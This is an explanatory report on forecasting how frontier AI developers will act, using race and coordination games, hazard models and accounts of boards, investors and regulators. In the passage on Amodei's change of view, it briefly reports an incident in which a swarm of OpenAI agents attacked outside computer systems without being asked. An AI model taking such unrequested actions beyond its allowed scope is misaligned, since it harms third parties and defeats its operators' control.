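# Forecasting the incentives and beliefs of future AI developers

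## The forecasting problem: actors, incentives and beliefs

Forecasting the behaviour of AI developers means predicting what they will choose to do with the advanced AI they build. A developer here is a company or state project that builds systems at or near the frontier, which is the most capable AI in existence at a given time, released or not. Most AI forecasting instead predicts when systems will reach a given level of ability, based on trends in computing power, spending and test scores. But even a perfect forecast of abilities would leave open what happens next, because a developer could sell the same system, keep it in-house, or provide it to a government first.

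In April 2026, the American company Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws in widely used software that had gone unnoticed for almost twenty years. *US AI Companies Caught in a "Prisoner's Dilemma"* (凤凰网科技 [Phoenix Technology], 2026), a Chinese report that relays the American outlet Axios, says the news drew the Trump administration in as a gatekeeper for the industry. Someone who had predicted the month in which a model would gain this ability would still have had to guess how Anthropic and Washington would respond. Since June 2026, a presidential order has also let companies choose whether to give the US government certain models up to 30 days before wider release, as Banyan Hill's *The Big Problem With Slowing Down AI* describes.

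### Who chooses, and what there is to forecast

"Anthropic will release it" and "China will race" are both shorthand for decisions that several groups influence. Company leaders control research schedules and release calendars. Staff can refuse, petition or leave. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI research. Financial Express' *Who will put on the brakes first?* recounts that two months later the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, reportedly giving up shares he had not yet earned. Boards can replace a leader, and investors can withhold money. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking market dominance ahead of share listings that could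 raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Governments can fund development or forbid it, and President Trump has rejected a slowdown because he fears losing ground to China.

These groups want different things. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, describes overlapping races among states, firms and researchers, each with its own incentives. It then simplifies by assuming that countries steer their companies. This assumption is reasonable in a model, but a forecaster has to check whether it holds in each case.

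Forecasting any one of these actors requires predicting its options, incentives and beliefs. Its options are the choices open to it. Its incentives are what it gains or loses from each choice, given what others do. Its beliefs are the probabilities it gives to things it cannot observe, such as the danger of its own system or a rival's progress. Each can change while the others stay the same. For example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, observed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. A change in the law would give companies a new option even if their wishes and beliefs did not change.

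Developers have incentives besides revenue, including the need to attract researchers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. He reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He has an obvious stake in that account, but the mechanism is plausible where a few researchers are very valuable.

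*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) gives an example in which a change in belief alone changes a state's decision. The state is on the verge of building superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. It believes that if it builds, it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of the system, which would put human survival at stake. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control itself, whether or not China keeps control. The state builds because that seems less risky. If it put the chance of China building at 5 percent instead, it would hold back, even though its goals were the same.

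### A game with two developers

Here, "racing" means developing AI as fast as possible and putting speed ahead of safety when the two conflict. "Pacing" means deliberately slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up. Companies can do this without halting training. In Amodei's version, they continue training but take the time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so.

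Suppose two developers each choose once, without seeing the other's choice. In each cell, the first number is the result's value to the developer on the left, and the second is its value to the rival.

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer paces** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Developer races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both developers do best if both pace. A developer does worst if it paces alone, because it falls behind and still faces the danger the rival creates. Let *p* be the probability the developer assigns to the rival pacing. Pacing is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. The two are equal at *p* = 2/3, and pacing is better above that.

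Two-thirds is a high threshold. A developer that sees a 50% chance of its rival pacing expects 2 from pacing and 2.5 from racing, so it races, even though it would most like both to pace. The rival makes the same calculation and will pace only if it is confident that the first developer will, so each has to judge how confident the other is as well as what the other wants.

An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no actor gains by departing alone. This game has two in which each side makes a definite choice. If both pace, a developer that switches drops from 4 to 3. If both race, one that switches drops from 2 to 0. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. (Some of the authors below say "trust dilemma" or "coordination game" for the same structure.)

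If the 3 is changed to a 5, racing alone beats pacing together. Racing is then worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 3*p*, which exceeds the 4*p* from pacing by 2 − *p*. That margin is always at least 1, so racing is better under any belief about the rival. In the only equilibrium, both race and get 2 each, although they would get 4 each if both paced. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND in 1950. In the usual story, the police question two suspects separately, and each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does.

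A forecaster can predict the outcome of the prisoner's dilemma from the payoffs alone, without knowing what the developers think of each other. In the stag hunt, two outcomes are consistent with the payoffs, and which one occurs depends on what the developers expect each other to do.

Beliefs also affect the payoffs. Suppose racing alone is worth 5 if all goes well and −5 if it ends in disaster, and the rest of the table stays the same. A developer that puts the chance of disaster at one in five values racing alone at 4 − 1 = 3, and is in a stag hunt. One that sees no danger values it at 5, and is in a prisoner's dilemma. The game changes when the perceived chance of disaster is one in ten. Two companies in the same market, with the same technology, could be playing different games because their leaders disagree about the risk. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues,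 2026) makes this point about states, whose decisions depend on the perceived cost of losing control rather than the actual cost.

Modellers express danger that builds up over time as a hazard, which is the rate at which a disaster occurs per unit of time, given that it has not yet occurred. At a constant hazard of 5 percent a year, the chance of getting through ten years is e^(−0.5), or about 61 percent. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a race between two profit-seeking firms. They find that racing is an equilibrium only when the hazard is low or intermediate, and that their form of pacing is an equilibrium only when the hazard is intermediate or high.

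### Which game is AI development?

The two games differ in whether a developer would still want to race if it could be sure that its rival was pacing. Much of the public argument does not help answer this question, though it appears to. *Pacing the Frontier* says that each company and country is under pressure "not to unilaterally slow". Financial Express says that every company may prefer a more cautious industry, but none wants to be the only cautious one. Phoenix Technology calls the same predicament a classic prisoner's dilemma. All three describe the result of pacing while a rival races, which is the 0 in the table and is the same in both games.

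The case for treating the race as a prisoner's dilemma is that a developer would keep racing even if its rivals stopped, because the prize is so large. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out this view in *Against racing to AGI*, though they reject it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as proficient as the best humans in every cognitive field. On this view, whoever controls it first gains enough of an advantage to dominate everyone else, so racing alone (a payoff of 4) beats joint restraint (3), and joint racing (2) beats being left behind (0). Critics of a moratorium reason in a similar way. According to Roussel and colleagues, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, pointed to Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment shortly after a public call to prohibit it. His announcement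 is decent evidence that a Chinese company will race while American ones do, but much weaker evidence about what Alibaba would do if the Americans had verifiably stopped.

Katzke and Futerman reply from the same premise. If the technology does confer a decisive military advantage, they argue, a nuclear-armed rival has reason to attack before it arrives. Losing control of such a system would be as bad as anything a state could suffer, and pulling ahead of every other military and every other AI probably requires very rapid improvement, which leaves little time to work out how to control the result. A state that recognized these risks would prefer not to build the system, provided it trusted its rival not to build one either. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 each if both states hold back, 1 each if both race, and 2 for a state that races alone while the other gets 0. With these payoffs, holding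 back is the better choice if the probability that the rival will do the same is above one-ninth, a much lower threshold than two-thirds. The amount of trust needed in a stag hunt therefore depends heavily on the payoffs.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They lower the value of joint racing from 2 to 1 because of the risks, and the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because theft of models, sabotage or a small lead could prevent the winner from dominating its rival. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. On those figures, though, racing is still never the worse choice, and it is the better one unless the rival is certain to pace. Their case therefore depends on a further claim, that a country which holds back makes its rival less likely to race, and a table of simultaneous choices cannot represent that effect.

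In Abraham and colleagues' model, the situation is a prisoner's dilemma if the expected gain from moving first exceeds the shared harm from rushing, and a coordination game if it does not. Different parts of AI development may also have different structures. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theoretic test scenarios for AI safety, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. The two sides can face different incentives too. Roussel and colleagues find conditions under which the leader pauses but the laggard does not, because it sees a chance to overtake.

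The dispute is mainly about quantities nobody has measured, chiefly how valuable a lead is and how dangerous it is to gain one. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, called it an open question whether an AI race would produce a collective action problem at all, and it remains open. They add that any adjustment that solves a prisoner's dilemma also solves a stag hunt, but not the reverse. In a stag hunt, proof that a rival is holding back would be enough to make a developer hold back too, whereas in a one-off prisoner's dilemma the developer would still do better by racing.

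### Why the choices are hard to forecast

An insurer can be wrong about every individual driver and still be right about the total, because its errors average out. A handful of AI companies and two leading states are too few for that, and they influence one another. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on Saturday, 12 September 2026. A forecast of their stated positions that was sound on Friday could have been useless by Sunday.

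Forecasters also have no series of past cases to learn from. *To regulate or not* (Han et al., 2019) uses modelling because a technology's effects are hard to predict, and data on them scarce, until it is well developed and widely used. Repetition also affects the players' incentives. When the same parties play a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, the threat of retaliation can sustain cooperation, and the payoffs may come to resemble a stag hunt. Abraham and colleagues object that AGI is a one-time event, so the game ends once someone has it and the threat of later punishment no longer deters.

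The most important choices may be made in conditions without precedent. Recursive self-improvement ranges from AI systems helping people build more capable successors to AI systems building them without people. Some writers use the term only for the far end of that range, which is why Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* could describe it as not yet reached, while Amodei wrote in September 2026 that it was starting to happen across the industry. No one has observed how a board or a president behaves during a takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating AI programming to surpassing the best human experts.

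Much of the relevant information is secret. Companies hold models that outsiders have not seen, and Fudenberg and Koh show that pacing is harder to sustain when rivals learn of such progress late. Beliefs are even harder to observe, because the public evidence for them is mostly what leaders choose to announce. After the September endorsements, US vice president JD Vance said the companies' requests for regulation came off as "a bit of a Trojan horse". TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* noted that none of the companies had yet named a model it would delay. The companies could have made the same statements out of sincere alarm or to hamper smaller competitors.

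The people who lead AI developers also change roles or change their minds. A signatory of the July staff statement referred to Demis Hassabis as chief executive of Google DeepMind; in September, Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* called him its chairman. Amodei kept his job but changed his view on slowing down. He wrote that it had made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. He changed his mind in 2026 because of the speed at which AI was helping to build AI and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems without being asked to. To foresee his reversal, a forecaster would have had to predict both this evidence and his response to it.

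Finally, forecasts, including published scenarios, can alter the behaviour they describe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that the case for racing could become a self-fulfilling prophecy, and Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, says the same of the belief that doom is inevitable. The two-by-two game shows when this can happen. In the prisoner's dilemma, telling a developer that its rival will race changes nothing, because the developer would race anyway. In the stag hunt, a credible prediction of racing can push *p* below two-thirds and cause the race. Publicity can also discourage racing. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it "helps establish common knowledge" that the industry might need to coordinate.

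## What developers gain from speed, and models with a single decision

The tables above used invented payoffs. Real payoffs depend on customers, courts, regulators, investors and staff, and in most industries these reward care. Drug makers gain a great deal by reaching the market first, but they don't usually skip trials to get there. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written by three researchers then at OpenAI, gives the likely reason: in established industries, market pressure, liability law and regulation make companies pay for much of the harm their products do. AI companies face weaker versions of the same pressures.

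### Customers, courts and regulators

Customers will pay more for a safer product only if they can tell which product is safer. Few buyers can judge how safe a neural network is, and Askell and colleagues thought in 2019 that developers and regulators could not measure its risks well either. Buyers could wait to see which systems fail, but that is a poor way to learn when the failures cannot be undone.

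Some buyers demand more care from AI developers than others. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the Washington national security think tank CNAS, separates four markets. Businesses and governments tend to avoid risk. Consumers know less about what they are buying, and part of the harm may fall on other people. The fourth market is internal use, where a company uses its own AI to, for instance, target advertising better. The system then has no outside customer, and governments see little of what it does. A developer's mix of revenue is therefore a rough guide to how much care its market demands, but it becomes less useful the more the developer keeps its best systems to itself.

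Competition can also make products safer. For many kinds of accident, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) predicts that fierce competition will bring considerable investment in safety, because work on safety is hard to separate from work on quality. For example, an assistant that deletes its user's files will lose customers. But the paper also argues that companies neglect rare catastrophes, and it cites accounts of leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. Those accounts show that testing suffered under deadlines, but they are weaker evidence of how much the firms would have spent on safety without rivals.

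Liability law can make a company compensate people its product injures, including people who never bought it. But no company can pay out more than it owns, so it would lose about as much in a disaster that bankrupts it as in one a hundred times worse. Other harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, are too diffuse to blame on one developer. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that liability could still help, because survivable and unsurvivable disasters would stem from the same failure to align a system with human aims. A company that cannot estimate the odds of either would have to guard against both to avoid lawsuits over the survivable one. This works only if the company expects a court to hold it responsible and the same precautions prevent both kinds of disaster.

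Regulators can forbid a dangerous shortcut or fine a company for taking it. They need to understand the technology in detail to do this well, and they risk driving companies abroad if they act alone. They may also be too slow, since AI systems can do damage faster than people can react.

### What being first is worth

The first company to build something can patent it or keep it secret, make it hard for customers to switch, and hire scarce researchers before others do. A later entrant can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes and wait for clearer rules. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* cites work arguing that later entrants often do better than the first. It describes its own analysis as a pessimistic case, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

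Competition does not necessarily make companies release their systems sooner. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that first-mover advantages can cause premature release, and that this is more likely the more similar the firms' technologies are. But firms may also wait so that they can learn from a rival's release. Which effect is stronger depends on how much a firm loses by releasing second.

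A RAND study of early leads sets out two views on whether a lead in AGI would last. The first is that rivals would invest and imitate until the lead eroded, as with earlier technologies, and only the timing is uncertain. The second is that AGI is different enough that the leader could stay ahead permanently. Executives who hold the second view have reason to take far greater risks for a lead of a few months. They would also have less to fear from customers and courts, because a company that got years ahead could secure its advantage before either could respond.

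Askell and her co-authors reduce these pressures to five factors that make cooperation likelier. Their scheme fits the two-developer game from the previous section. Say that a developer gets *a* if both pace, *b* if it paces alone, *c* if it races alone and *d* if both race. In a stag hunt, it does better by pacing when the probability *p* that its rival will pace is above

(*d* − *b*) / [(*a* − *c*) + (*d* − *b*)].

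With the earlier payoffs of 4, 0, 3 and 2, this threshold is two-thirds. One of the five factors is trust, which is *p*. The others are a larger gain from pacing together (higher *a*), a smaller loss from pacing alone (higher *b*), a smaller gain from racing alone (lower *c*) and a worse result when both race (lower *d*). In this example, moving any one of the four payoffs by one point in that direction lowers the threshold to one-half. Fines for cutting corners reduce *c* and *d*, and customers who pay extra for safety raise *a* and *b*.

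The factors also reinforce each other. If a new law makes racing less profitable for both companies, each has more reason to expect the other to pace, so *p* rises as the threshold falls. A narrow gap between the leaders has the opposite effect, since a small cut in safety might be enough to overtake. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI addressed this danger by promising to "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful project that came close to AGI before it did.

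### Investors, recruits and boards

Investors and staff also affect the payoffs. Investors can see revenue and test rankings more easily than risk, and CNAS recommends more disclosure so that investors who care about safety can act on it. Researchers are scarce, so a company that loses its lead or reputation may lose them too. Many employees of technology companies care about how their products affect the world, so Askell and her co-authors think it implausible that AI companies want only profit. They assume it anyway, as a worst case, and warn that treating companies as profit-seekers can help make them so.

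Some people hope that a company's board of directors, which is supposed to have the last word, would stop it from building a fatal AI. If the head of Google DeepMind convinced the directors of its parent company, Alphabet, that the next training run would almost certainly kill everyone, they could still go ahead because a rival otherwise would. But they would be choosing their own deaths for no obvious gain. By stopping, Alphabet would also keep its large business outside AGI. On this argument, competition would not force any frontier company to knowingly build something fatal.

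The usual reply is that no board will hear anything so clear. Directors would get disputed estimates from people whose careers are at stake, alongside a forecast of enormous profits. Warnings may also fail to reach the board. Someone who becomes very cautious may lose influence over a laboratory's direction, or never gain it, so the laboratory could keep going even if each of its members was open to persuasion. The head of a subsidiary may also be unable to stop a project that the parent company's chief executive wants.

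Boards may also be unable to enforce their decisions. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. In *Stephen Fowler's Shortform*, an online discussion of a grant to OpenAI, Fowler counts the board's failure to remove Altman as a sign that the grant had bought little influence over the company's governance. The episode is good evidence that employees can force a board to reverse a decision. It is a weak test of the Alphabet argument, because the directors had not told staff that the alternative was extinction.

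### Racing to the precipice

The best-known formal model of an AI race leaves out these people and treats each developer as a single decision-maker. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman developed it at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and presented it in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), long before any company was close to building the systems they had in mind.

Several teams compete to build the first true AI. Each has a random ability between 0 and a maximum *µ*, with every value equally likely. Each then picks a level of safety *s* between 0, meaning no precautions, and 1, meaning complete safety. A team's score is its ability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose safety *s*, its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Only the winner's precautions matter, since no other team switches on an AI.

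A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's "enmity". A team with *e* = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 finds a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

In an example with two teams, *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, abilities can differ by up to 2, while a team can gain at most 1 by dropping every precaution. In the first case, neither team knows any abilities, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the reduction adds *ε* to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = *µ*/(2*e*), which here equals 1. Both teams therefore choose complete safety, and the risk is zero. If *µ* were 1, shortcuts would matter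 more relative to ability. Both teams would choose *s* = 0.5, and half of all races would end in disaster.

Now suppose each team knows its own ability but not its rival's. In equilibrium, a team with ability *x* chooses *s* = *x*/2. Abler teams are more careful because they expect to win, while weaker teams take more risk. If the abilities are 1.2 and 0.8, the teams choose safety levels of 0.6 and 0.4, the abler team wins by 0.6 to 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 40 percent.

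If both teams know both abilities, the weaker one knows it can compete only by taking risks. With enmity at its maximum it has nothing to lose, so it drops all precautions and scores 0.8. The abler team, which wins ties in this model, must cut its own safety to 0.4 to match that score, and the chance of disaster rises to 60 percent. In general, the leader can keep a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

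In some races the extra knowledge reduces the risk of disaster. With abilities of 1.8 and 0.6, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.9 if it knew only its own ability, leaving a 10 percent chance of disaster. If it also knows how far ahead it is, it chooses complete safety. But with these settings, the added risk in close races outweighs the reduced risk in lopsided ones. The formulas give the following average chances of disaster for *µ* = 2.

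| | No team knows any ability | Each knows its own | All know all abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Reducing enmity never makes a race more dangerous. Adding teams usually does, except when teams know only their own abilities and ability matters a great deal. At *µ* = 10 and *e* = 1, two teams face a 1.3 percent chance of disaster and five teams about 0.5 percent. In that setting only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

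The same reasoning explains why knowledge can be harmful. When teams know only their own abilities, the winner is dangerous only if it is weak, which means all the others must be weaker still. This becomes very unlikely as *µ* grows. When everyone's ability is public, the winner can be dangerous if the runner-up is close behind, which is much more common. Armstrong and colleagues add that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge if enmity and *µ* are both low. With two teams and both values at 0.5, the risk is 67 percent with public knowledge and 78 percent with private knowledge.

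The result on information depends on the rule that the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) replaced that rule with a chance of winning that rises with a team's lead, and they call the steepness of this rise the decisiveness of the race. In their main example, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is above about 6. At that value, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives 95 percent. If luck plays a larger part than this, it is safer for rivals to know where they stand, because shortcuts improve the chance of winning less and states that are far apart compete less. Not knowing even one's own ability is still at least as safe as knowing it privately, but no real developer can choose that.

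The paper illustrates the pattern with the Cold War. Sputnik showed the United States in October 1957 that it was narrowly behind, and it hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months. Soviet leaders hid the facts about their missile program and boasted about it. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles as fast as it could. Better information in 1961 showed that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles, compared with 40 for the United States. These cases were chosen to fit the theory, so they help clarify it but don't test it.

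AI companies today fall between the model's settings because they can test each other's released systems within hours but have to guess at what rivals hold back. Whether more openness would make them race less depends on how close they are to each other and how much a small lead affects the outcome. The second factor is the same unresolved question about the value of being first.

Emery-Xu and his co-authors also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. When the loser's tests are dangerous too, both sides take fewer precautions in the case where neither knows its own ability or the other's. Caution still slows each side just as much, but the other side's carelessness can cause a disaster anyway.

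### Why companies race towards something they expect to be bad

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a team can gain speed only by giving up safety, and its ability depends on luck. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) instead give each firm limited resources, such as researchers and computing power, to divide between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety delays AGI but lowers the chance of "doom", their word for an existential catastrophe.

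They find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms raises both the industry's total speed and the chance that AGI, once reached, brings doom. A firm with no rivals gains from speed only by getting its prize earlier, while a firm with rivals also gains by taking the prize from someone else. Taking the prize is worth a lot to the firm, so every competitor spends resources on it, even though the industry as a whole gains nothing. Much of the added danger falls on others. Economists call this kind of harm an externality, and the hazard externality is the danger that a developer creates for others and therefore leaves out of its own calculation.

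Reaching AGI has a positive expected value for the firm that does so until the number of firms passes what the authors call a critical market size. Beyond that size, the expected value is negative, but the firms still race. Dziuda explained in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

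Suppose the first firm to reach AGI gains 20 if there is no disaster, and a disaster costs every firm 100, whoever causes it. If the chance of disaster is one in four, reaching AGI first is worth 0.75 × 20 − 0.25 × 100 = −10, so a firm that could stop the whole industry would do so. But if a rival gets there first, the firm faces the same danger without the prize, and its expected payoff is −25. Winning is 15 better than losing, so the firm races. With these payoffs, the value of reaching AGI first turns negative when the chance of disaster passes one in six. If each extra firm adds to the danger, enough firms will push it past that point.

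The example also shows that the argument about Alphabet's directors is strong when disaster is nearly certain. The advantage of winning over losing is 20 times the chance that all goes well. It is 15 at a 25 percent risk of disaster but only 0.2 at 99 percent, where almost any scruple or expense would outweigh it. So directors who were sure of disaster would probably stop, as the argument claims, but directors who saw a 25 percent risk could vote to continue without being ignorant or indifferent to survival. The second case is more worrying, and a board is far more likely to face it.

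*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a similar conclusion using a different model. It treats AGI as an investment that a firm can postpone, and finds a "suicide region" in which competition makes firms invest and deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by doing so. Because two separate derivations give similar results, the conclusion is less likely to be a quirk of one set of equations. It still depends on each firm believing that another will build AGI if it does not. A firm would have a reason to stay out, which the example omits, if it thought its withdrawal would slow the others or make the eventual winner more careful.

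That opening also matters in the work of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. If one firm can credibly commit to a slower and safer path, its rivals should slow down too, and everyone can end up better off. A government project that put safety first could have a similar effect. Limits on computing power are less reliable. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they raise or lower the chance of doom depends on whether the market is above or below a critical size. With few competitors, a richer firm may spend more on safety as well as on speed, so cutting its resources could make the outcome worse.

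The model also offers a possible explanation for AI companies' requests for regulation. A firm caught in such a race would profit from a rule that slowed every firm, including itself, so it could want regulation without being altruistic or plotting against smaller rivals. Bueno de Mesquita made this point to UChicago Harris. It is consistent with executives warning of catastrophe while investing billions, but it does not establish their motives.

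A model that one of the three co-authors published a year earlier casts doubt on the prediction about the number of competitors, because in that model two competitors are the worst case. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) has players choose how tightly to restrict a technology. Looser restrictions make it more powerful, but past some unknown threshold it destroys everyone, and the least careful player's choice determines whether that happens. A single developer would be fairly safe, but adding a rival creates the danger. Each further rival makes it less likely that one player's small extra risk will decide who wins, so players are less tempted to take that risk. Polborn's explanation applies when the prize is fairly small compared with the loss from a catastrophe.

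So a merger between two of five AI companies would reduce the danger according to the 2026 model, and could increase it according to the 2025 model. The predictions differ because the models rest on different assumptions about competition. Firms divide a fixed pool of resources in the 2026 model, while in the 2025 model a firm that shows restraint loses only competitive strength. Both sets of assumptions are defensible. A forecaster can be fairly confident that some competition is more dangerous than none, but not that five competitors are more dangerous than four.

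### One decision, one mind

In these models, a developer makes its choice only once, whereas actual companies revise theirs all the time. In December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI after Google's Gemini had overtaken ChatGPT on important tests, and moved resources away from planned products. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman knew they were simplifying. They describe teams gradually cutting safety in response to each other until none wants to go further, and their equilibrium is the point where this process ends. But an accident, a new law or a change of leadership could interrupt it long before then.

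The order of moves can matter even without such surprises. In Polborn's game, it is always an equilibrium for everyone to be as reckless as possible, because one player's caution cannot protect anybody while the others stay reckless. Safer equilibria may also exist. Players who choose simultaneously could end up in any of the equilibria, but only the best one remains if they choose in turn. The payoffs are the same in both versions, so a forecaster who had measured them perfectly would still need to know who moves first and whether the others can see that move.

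Askell and colleagues think one-shot games make the prospects for cooperation look too bleak, because repeated play can sustain it. The exception is when progress is too rapid to allow a second round. The race may also have no fixed end. If companies are competing to stay ahead indefinitely, a leader with a comfortable margin has less reason to trade safety for speed than in a race to a fixed goal, where any lead might be the last. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) covers both kinds of model, contrasting work on the prize for arriving first with Fudenberg and Koh's race, in which two firms choose how fast to advance as the safety threshold rises.

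The assumption that a company has one set of preferences is harder to fix. Enmity is a single number in *Racing to the Precipice*, the same for every team, but it could vary a great deal within one company. An investor who owns shares in several AI developers may care little which of them wins. A founder who believes that a rival would misuse AGI may care a lot, and a researcher with friends at both companies may fall somewhere in between. Their estimates of the danger differ too. Polborn shows that the most reckless player sets the level of risk for an entire industry, even if all the others would prefer more caution. Whether the most reckless person does the same within a company depends on who can overrule whom, and the formal chain of command was a misleading guide to that at OpenAI in 2023.

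## Models in which developers watch and answer each other

Askell and her co-authors thought that repeated play could sustain cooperation unless progress was too fast to allow a second round. The evolutionary model in *To regulate or not* makes that condition more precise. Two developers work through a number of rounds towards a large prize and share a smaller benefit after each round. Taking precautions reduces a developer's payoff and limits it to speed 1. Skipping them lets it move at a higher speed *s*, but with probability *p* it suffers a disaster and loses everything it has earned. Some developers always take precautions, some never do, and others reciprocate, taking them in the first round and then copying what their rival did in the previous one. In a population of 100 developers, those that do badly tend to imitate those that do well rather than plan ahead, and the modellers record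 which strategies spread.

When the prize is near, reciprocity makes no difference, because a careless developer gets ahead in the first round and a rival that copies it from the second round on never catches up. Two careful developers share the prize, as do two careless ones, who reach it *s* times as fast but keep it only with probability 1 − *p*. Carelessness is therefore worse for the pair if (1 − *p*)*s* is below 1, or equivalently if *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. But a careless developer that meets a careful one takes the whole prize, so care spreads through imitation only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). With *s* = 1.5, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. When *p* is between them, carelessness spreads even though everyone would do better if everyone were careful.

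Reciprocity works when the prize is so distant that the benefits of each round outweigh it. Using an earlier version of the model, Han, Pereira and colleagues found in *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (2019) that reciprocity did best where outsiders seldom catch unsafe work, because a reciprocator then falls behind for only one round. But the bleak result for near prizes depends on the extreme assumption that a one-round lead wins the entire prize, even in a race of 100 rounds.

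### A race above a moving safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026) models two developers who plan ahead and can change speed at any moment in response to each other. Each picks a speed between 0 and 1. A safety threshold, the highest level of capability that is safe to develop, rises at a speed *g* between 0 and 1, whatever the developers do. There is no danger while both stay at or below the threshold. Once either goes above it, both face the risk of a disaster that would permanently end both developers' profits. This risk depends only on the more advanced developer.

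Racing here means moving at full speed, which is 1, and pacing means moving along the threshold at speed *g*. A developer's profit grows at a rate *α* when it races and shrinks at a rate *β* when its rival does. Each developer's profit therefore grows at *α* − *β* a year if both race, and at *g*(*α* − *β*) if both pace.

The simplest case has the same hazard *λ* everywhere above the threshold. Suppose that both developers start on the threshold, earn profits of 1 a year and discount the future at a rate *r*. An income that starts at 1 and grows at a rate *k* is worth 1/(*r* − *k*) today, and a constant hazard works like extra discounting. So the two paths are worth

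joint pacing: 1 / [*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)]

joint racing: 1 / [*r* + *λ* − (*α* − *β*)]

Pacing is worth more if the first denominator is smaller than the second. The discount rate cancels, which leaves

*λ* > (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

The left-hand side is the danger from racing, and the right-hand side is the extra growth it brings. With *r* = 0.15, *α* − *β* = 0.10 and *g* = 0.5, the cut-off is a hazard of 5 percent a year. Joint pacing is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05) = 10 years of today's profit. Joint racing is worth 14.3 years at a hazard of 2 percent, 10 at 5 percent, and 6.7 at 10 percent.

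At the cut-off, the developers are indifferent between a hazard of 5 percent a year, which brings disaster after 20 years on average, and no disaster at all. In the model they understand the danger but care only about profits, so a government that counted everyone else's losses would want pacing at far lower hazards.

Fudenberg and Koh also let the hazard grow as the frontier moves further above the threshold. They summarise this rising hazard as an "effective hazard", the constant rate at which racing would have the same value. In this case patience does matter, because a patient developer gives more weight to the high hazards that come late in a race.

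### Three regions

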